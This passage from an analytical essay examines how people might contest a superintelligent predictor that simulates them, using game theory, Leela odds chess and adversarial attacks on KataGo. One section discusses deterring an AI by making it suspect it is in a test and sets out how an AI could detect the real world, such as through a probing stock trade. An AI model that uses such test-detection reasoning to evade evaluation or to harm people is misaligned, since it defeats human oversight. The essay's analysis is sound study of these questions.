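The chance in the third column can't rise above the 1 percent the keeper gives the claim, while in the last column a liar can overcome almost any doubt by claiming more copies. Neal discusses a similar objection that Bostrom has made to the reasoning behind the last column. That reasoning would make a philosopher almost certain that the universe contains trillions of intelligent species rather than a few, despite strong evidence against it. For threats, at least, the third column is the safer guide, because a blackmailer can claim a larger number without any effort.

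Counting may not make sense at all. *The Hour I First Believed* also considers that identical copies may share a single stream of consciousness, and that the AI would capture most of it by making the copies differ from the original. One reader replied that a perfect replica on the Moon would then make the person on Earth half as conscious. In a later post, *On whether we’re living in a simulation*, Aaronson says he was never strongly convinced by the argument that we are probably simulated because most people with experiences like ours will be.

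### Making the stronger side doubt

A weaker party can try the same trick on a stronger one. In Elga's story, Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the Moon. A group of philosophers tells him, truthfully, that they have put a duplicate of him in a replica of the base, that the duplicate is reading the same message, and that they will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Dr. Evil can't be sure that he is the original, so Elga concludes that he should surrender. Azhar and colleagues agree, provided he fears torture more than he values his plans.

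Elga is uneasy about this conclusion because Dr. Evil could have prepared for it. He could have filled his base with hundreds of copies of his own mind and arranged for each to suffer if it surrendered. When he received the message, he would then think he was most likely one of those copies, and would refuse to surrender. The philosophers could respond with thousands of copies and Dr. Evil with millions. Against a superintelligence, the person would almost certainly lose such a race, because they have far less computing power. They would also need a copy of the superintelligence to start.

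Some AI researchers have proposed a version that doesn't require copying a finished superintelligence. Its developers would train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one and repeat this several times. When the AI finally reached the real world, it might suspect that this was another test and leave people alone. Even a slight suspicion could matter. Suppose the AI expects eventually to control 1,000 units of resources, of which people now hold 1, and believes it would lose everything if it attacked people in a test. If it sees a 1 percent chance that it is in a test, attacking carries an average loss of 10 units and an average gain of only 0.99.

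*What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI would recognize the real world. The real world is large enough to explain how the AI came to exist, and it contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run. The AI could also test its surroundings by making a brilliant stock trade. People might respond with a billion trades over the next day. Its developers could fake a billion foolish trades, but not trades as intelligent as the ones people would make in response. AI systems can already often tell when someone is testing them.

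This is a strong reply to developers who are less intelligent than the AI they want to fool, but it doesn't rule out a more powerful simulator that can edit the AI's thoughts. Bostrom suggests that simulators may live in simulations too, so even very powerful beings could face punishment from those running their world. According to the supplement, a superintelligence might worry about this a little, but there is no reason to think such simulators would want it to spare people. They might equally want the opposite, and the resources people control would be very useful to an AI that was starting to expand. Bostrom likewise thinks that living in a simulation would have little effect on what we should expect, because we know so little about what the simulators want.

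A defender of the tactic could point to simulators with a reason to care, such as a future human civilization that tests AIs to see which ones spare people. The person could promise to help run those tests, and the predictor could check in its own simulation whether the promise was sincere. But if the predictor is in the real world and destroys everyone, nobody will be left to run the tests. The predictor could be inside a test only if people had already survived a similar danger.

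## Advantages that do not depend on being unpredictable

A person who starts from a good enough position can win without hiding anything, whereas coins, secrets and doubts about who is the copy all work by leaving the predictor unsure of something. In the game of Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Suppose there are heaps of three and five counters, and the person moves first. They take two from the larger heap, leaving three in each, and then match each of the predictor's moves by taking the same number from the other heap. The predictor always faces two equal heaps, so it can never take the last counter, even if a perfect simulation shows it all the person's replies in advance.

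### Positions that win against any forecast

A position is *dominant* for the person if they can carry out a single strategy *s* that wins against every strategy *t* open to the opponent. Neither door in the two-door game is such a strategy. In a dominant position, the person could publish *s* before the game and still win.

A player can know that a winning strategy exists without knowing what it is. Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, mentions Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. Hex has no draws, so one of the players must have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first could place a stone anywhere and then use that strategy themselves, since an extra stone never does any harm. The first player can therefore always win, but this argument doesn't reveal the winning moves. An enhanced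 human who could work them out would be able to win every game in which they moved first.

Some games offer no such position at the start. Checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Nobody has solved chess, but Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* reports that most games between engines, or between people using them, end in draws. In such games the person needs some other advantage, such as an extra piece.

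The predictor's strategies include anything it can do, whether or not the rules allow it. If it can sweep the counters off the table, a winning position in Nim doesn't guarantee a win.

Mistakes also matter. If a win takes 70 correct moves in a row and the person has a 99 percent chance of finding each one, they win only about half the time. At 99.9 percent, they win 93 percent of the time. A large lead helps because it lets them recover from some mistakes.

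Predicting an opponent who has a winning strategy is useful only if they can make mistakes in playing it. The predictor can then steer towards positions where the simulated copy errs, which may mean avoiding the moves that theory recommends. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* notes that minimax play, which assumes the best possible reply to every move, is optimal only if both players are rational.

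### Ismail's no-go theorem

Ismail asks whether a machine could be superhuman at every game. He proves that it couldn't if three assumptions hold:

1. *Freedom of the mind*: only the human has access to their own brain, so the machine can't copy it and predict their decisions.
2. *Access*: the human can read the machine's code and knows its strategy.
3. *Rationality*: the human chooses whatever pays them most against that strategy.

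A player outperforms an opponent if it earns more on average when the two play the game in both roles, however often they repeat it. A machine is superhuman if it outperforms the human in at least one game, the human never outperforms it, and experts never judge its play to be below the human average.

The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue while the total prize grows. These payoffs for a ten-turn game fit his calculations:

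| Who stops | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| First player, on turn 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Second player, on turn 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Second player, on turn 6 | 5 | 8 |
| First player, on turn 7 | 8 | 7 |
| First player, on turn 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Second player, on turn 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Nobody | 12 | 11 |

On turn 10, the second player gets 12 by stopping and 11 by continuing, so they stop. The first player can foresee this and stops on turn 9 to get 10 instead of 9. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, so the first player stops on turn 1 and the two leave with 2 and 1. In experiments, people playing long games of this kind overwhelmingly continue at first, and earn much more.

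A machine that stopped on turn 1 more than three-quarters of the time would average less than 2 × 0.75 + 12 × 0.25 = 4.5. Ismail counts this as below average, so a superhuman machine has to continue past turn 1 at least a quarter of the time. But a human who has read its code can stop just before it does. If the machine moves first and plans to stop on turn 7, the human stops on turn 6 and gets 8 while the machine gets 5. If the machine moves second and plans to stop on turn 8, the human stops on turn 7 and gets 8 while the machine gets 7. The human outperforms the machine, so the machine isn't superhuman.

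The theorem depends heavily on the experts' verdict. A machine that always stopped at its first chance would tie with this human, because each would get 2 when moving first and 1 when moving second. Ismail's definition rules that machine out only because ordinary people playing each other earn more.

The first assumption fails if the machine can simulate the person in detail. If it foresees that the person will stop on turn 6, it can stop on turn 5. Ismail accepts that the theorem then no longer holds, and says that the winner may depend on the machine's computing power, as in other attempts to out-compute a predictor. Deciding by coin toss doesn't restore the assumption, which also requires that the machine be unable to predict the probabilities of the person's decisions. The person will also usually lack access to the superintelligence's code.

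The journal version, *Exploring the constraints on artificial general intelligence* (Ismail, 2024), calls the first assumption "strategic unpredictability" and reports that dropping any one assumption removes the contradiction. King's College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024) says more plainly that a machine may outperform a predictable player in all possible games.

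"May" means only that the theorem no longer rules this out. A simulated person can still win from a dominant position, because Ismail's definition requires the players to swap roles, which cancels any advantage in the starting position. In the Nim game, each player wins once when they swap roles, so neither outperforms the other. A person who always moves first in that game beats even a machine that is superhuman by this definition.

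### Chess against an engine that starts behind

Most real leads fall between a winning Nim position and an equal game. Games in which a chess engine starts without some of its pieces show how large a lead superior skill can overcome. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing against itself, is rated above 3,600, compared with 2,833 for the top human, Magnus Carlsen, according to VnExpress' Vietnamese news report *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about ten times as much.

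In March 2024, Leela gave up a knight and lost 3–7 to the grandmaster David Navara. Its developers then trained special networks for playing from behind. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses against another grandmaster, Aleksandr Lenderman, at the same handicap. In a match with Awonder Liang, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), the engine won six games, drew seven and lost one. These are some of the results from 2025 and 2026:

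| Date | Leela's handicap | Human side | Human's thinking time | Score for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Knight | Joel Benjamin | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 3.5–4.5 |
| 2025 | Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 14–2 |
| 2025 | Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| November 2025 | Rook | Players with an average rating of 2,166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
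| March 2026 | Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14–20 |

Benjamin, a former US champion, won his first two games by keeping the pawns locked in symmetrical positions, which engines have long handled badly. He later miscalculated and lost a game, then accepted draws from better positions to protect his lead. Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, had expected an extra rook to make more of a difference and was surprised to lose, according to Kaufman in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

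Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes the November event, which offered prize money for wins and draws and took precautions against cheating. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a single graphics card. It played 31 games without one of its rooks, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5. No human won with an accuracy score below 97 percent on the chess site Lichess, and some who scored 90 to 92 percent lost. The report estimates that in slow games, a player rated about 2,400 would be Leela's equal with an extra rook, as would a player rated about 2,600 with an extra knight.

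The 2026 challenge offered $300 to the first strong player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports more than 400 games at the time limit in the table. Only Xiong, one of the strongest fast players in the world, finished with more than half the points, and he had a losing record on his first day. Beating the engine took more than 70 moves on average. Draws were fairly easy to get because Leela would usually allow a repetition while still far behind. They did little to help a player win the prize, but they would be enough for someone who only needed to avoid losing.

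So a better mind can overcome a lead that looks decisive, as long as the weaker player still has many chances to make mistakes. None of these people faced an opponent that had simulated them. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* attributes Leela's improvement first to a setting called contempt, which makes the engine choose moves as if its opponent were weaker, and then to the special networks. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler observes that an engine giving odds has to keep up the tension, even if that means accepting a worse position, and that playing the best moves matters much less.

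A predictor with a copy of the opponent could also rehearse the game, trying different plans until the copy makes a losing mistake, just as it could search for a threat that works. If the person would make the same mistake in the real game, they may lose even with an extra queen. But if their mistakes depend on momentary fluctuations that the copy doesn't share, the predictor learns only which plans work more often than others.

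The chess results also overstate the human's chances, because someone else removed the engine's pieces and the engine had no option but to play chess.

### Weak players who beat superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found another way for a weaker player to win. They trained programs to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The attacking programs followed the ordinary rules, but during training and play they could consult a copy of KataGo's network to see how it would respond. The strongest attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat it. Training it took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

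The attacker won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which it then surrounded and captured. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring. More calculation reduced the weakness but didn't remove it. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72 percent of the time.

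Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the trick from the game records. He beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would beat anyone in almost every game.

Several defenses worked against one attacker and failed against the next. The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early. It lost all 1,000 test games when the researchers blocked such passes, but further training produced the ring attack. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The old attacker then lost all 50 games against one new version of KataGo. After more training, the attacker won 47 percent of its games against the same network, even with KataGo set to search much more. *Can Go AIs be adversarially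 robust?* (2024) reports an attacker that used no rings. It won 91 percent of its games against the strongest network from the end of 2023 by repeatedly getting KataGo to give away two stones, though this worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

These results show that a mind can, on average, perform far better than people and still have a weakness a person can learn to exploit. A superintelligence might have one too. But Wang and colleagues think that much more defensive training might make KataGo impractical to exploit, and Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

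But in the computer experiments, the weaker side had the simulation. The attacker could consult a copy of KataGo, which followed a fixed policy and had no information about its opponent. Here, the predictor has a copy of the person. If the person found a weakness, the predictor could watch the copy exploit it, provided it simulated the whole encounter, including its own responses. Otherwise it might overlook the danger, as KataGo did. After seeing the loss, it could correct the weakness or refuse to play Go.

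### What each enhancement attacks

A person who thinks fast enough can act before the predictor finishes simulating them. Suppose the predictor's machine runs a copy 60 times as fast as an ordinary brain, so that it reproduces an hour of ordinary thought in a minute. If the person thinks 100 times as fast as they used to, their next hour contains 100 ordinary hours of thought, which the machine takes 100 minutes to reproduce. The predictor can overcome this advantage by using more hardware, or by noticing a habit that it can forecast without simulating all that thought.

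Thinking faster also helps a human make fewer of the mistakes that a stronger opponent depends on, even if that opponent can simulate the human perfectly. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the engine without its queen played at a level between 2,000 and 2,700, depending on the time limit. In the Jerusalem report, the engine without a rook performed about 600 points worse when each human had two hours for 60 moves than when each had five minutes. The slow and fast games had different human players, so the comparison is rough.

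In *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, Kaufman estimates that Nakamura, playing with an extra knight, would be about equal to the engine if he had 10 minutes plus 5 seconds a move, only three times the thinking time he had when he lost 14–2. A participant in the discussion doubted that extra time could make so much difference.

A larger memory can hold secrets made after the scan, but it also helps a person who has none. Someone who has memorized a complete winning strategy makes fewer mistakes for the predictor to exploit. A larger memory can also help a person learn from a long series of failures. A Lichess player called ArnieChipmunk needed almost 100 attempts to beat the rook-odds bot with the black pieces. Repeated attempts against an opponent that barely changes are a slow substitute for simulating it. They are riskier against the predictor, which would learn from the same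 games.

Modifying one's own mind after the scan can make the copy's structure inaccurate. But if the person works out the change by themselves, a copy with the same inputs will work out the same change, so they need to choose it using something the copy lacks. Suppose eight secret coin tosses select one of 256 possible changes, and the predictor knows the list. This gives the person an eight-bit secret, worth at most four escapes on average in the two-door game against a predictor with unlimited computing power. They could have gained as much by using the tosses directly, without the risk of damaging their mind. A change that makes them a better player doesn't need to be secret, but a predictor that trusted the person it scanned enough to lend them money may refuse to lend to them after the change.

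Knowing how the predictor works makes it easier to predict. Ismail's second assumption is that the human has this knowledge, and the attackers in Go had it too. They didn't need a perfect model of KataGo. Predicting KataGo's moves exactly would have meant repeating all of its calculations at every step of the attacker's own. Wang and colleagues mostly used a model that needed much less computation because it assumed that KataGo chose moves without looking ahead, and the attacker still won. An enhanced human might likewise find a weakness in a predictor too powerful for them to simulate.

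Understanding the weakness also seems more useful than having a program that exploits it. When the researchers tried their attacker on two other superhuman Go programs, it won only 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine, who understood the weakness, beat Leela Zero when it was examining 100,000 positions a move, and other people have used the same attack against several more programs.

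Of these enhancements, knowledge of the predictor helps most when a person starts with no lead, since it let players who lose to amateurs beat a program that professionals can't beat. It is probably also the hardest to get, because a superintelligence is unlikely to give anyone a copy of itself to practice against and can change between games. Speed and memory have less dramatic effects, but they help a person keep a lead even when the predictor knows about both improvements.

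### Whether the predictor would agree to play

A predictor with foresight can avoid contests it would lose. If the person can win nine out of ten available contests whatever the predictor does, the predictor will choose the tenth. Being unbeatable at Nim doesn't help if the predictor can choose a different game. The person would need an advantage in every contest the predictor could choose, which favors general improvements over mastery of one game.

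The person should also be suspicious if the predictor invites them to play. Suppose they are 90 percent sure, in each of 1,000 positions, that they would win, and they are right about 900 of them. The predictor knows which 900. It offers to play all 100 positions it would win and, through error or for some other reason, one in twenty of those it would lose. The person would then win only 45 of the 145 positions they are offered, so an offer lowers their chance of winning from 90 percent to 31 percent.

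The predictor can also prevent the person from reaching a winning position. If it foresees that the person will fetch a ladder from the shed and leave by a window, it can lock the shed the day before. But this requires predicting further ahead, which leaves more time for events outside the simulation to change the person's plans. If such an event changes them on one day in a hundred, the chance that none has done so after 100 days is 37 percent. The predictor may therefore fail to prevent an advantage that depends on a friend's unexpected visit, even if it can foresee exactly how the person will use that advantage.

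The predictor also can't always choose the contest. A fire may force both sides to act, or a third party may set the rules, as the organizers of the chess matches did. Sometimes the predictor will enter a contest it knows it will lose, because refusing would be worse. Suppose the person owns something worth 10 to the predictor and will sell it only if the two first play the Nim game for a stake of 6. The predictor plays, loses 6, gets the item and ends up 4 better off, while the person has in effect used their advantage in the game to charge 6 for the item.

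A person who only wants the predictor to leave them alone wins if it never tries to confine them, and they don't have to prove that they could have escaped. If confining them would take any effort, a predictor that foresees failure has no reason to try, just as it has no reason to threaten someone who never gives in to threats.
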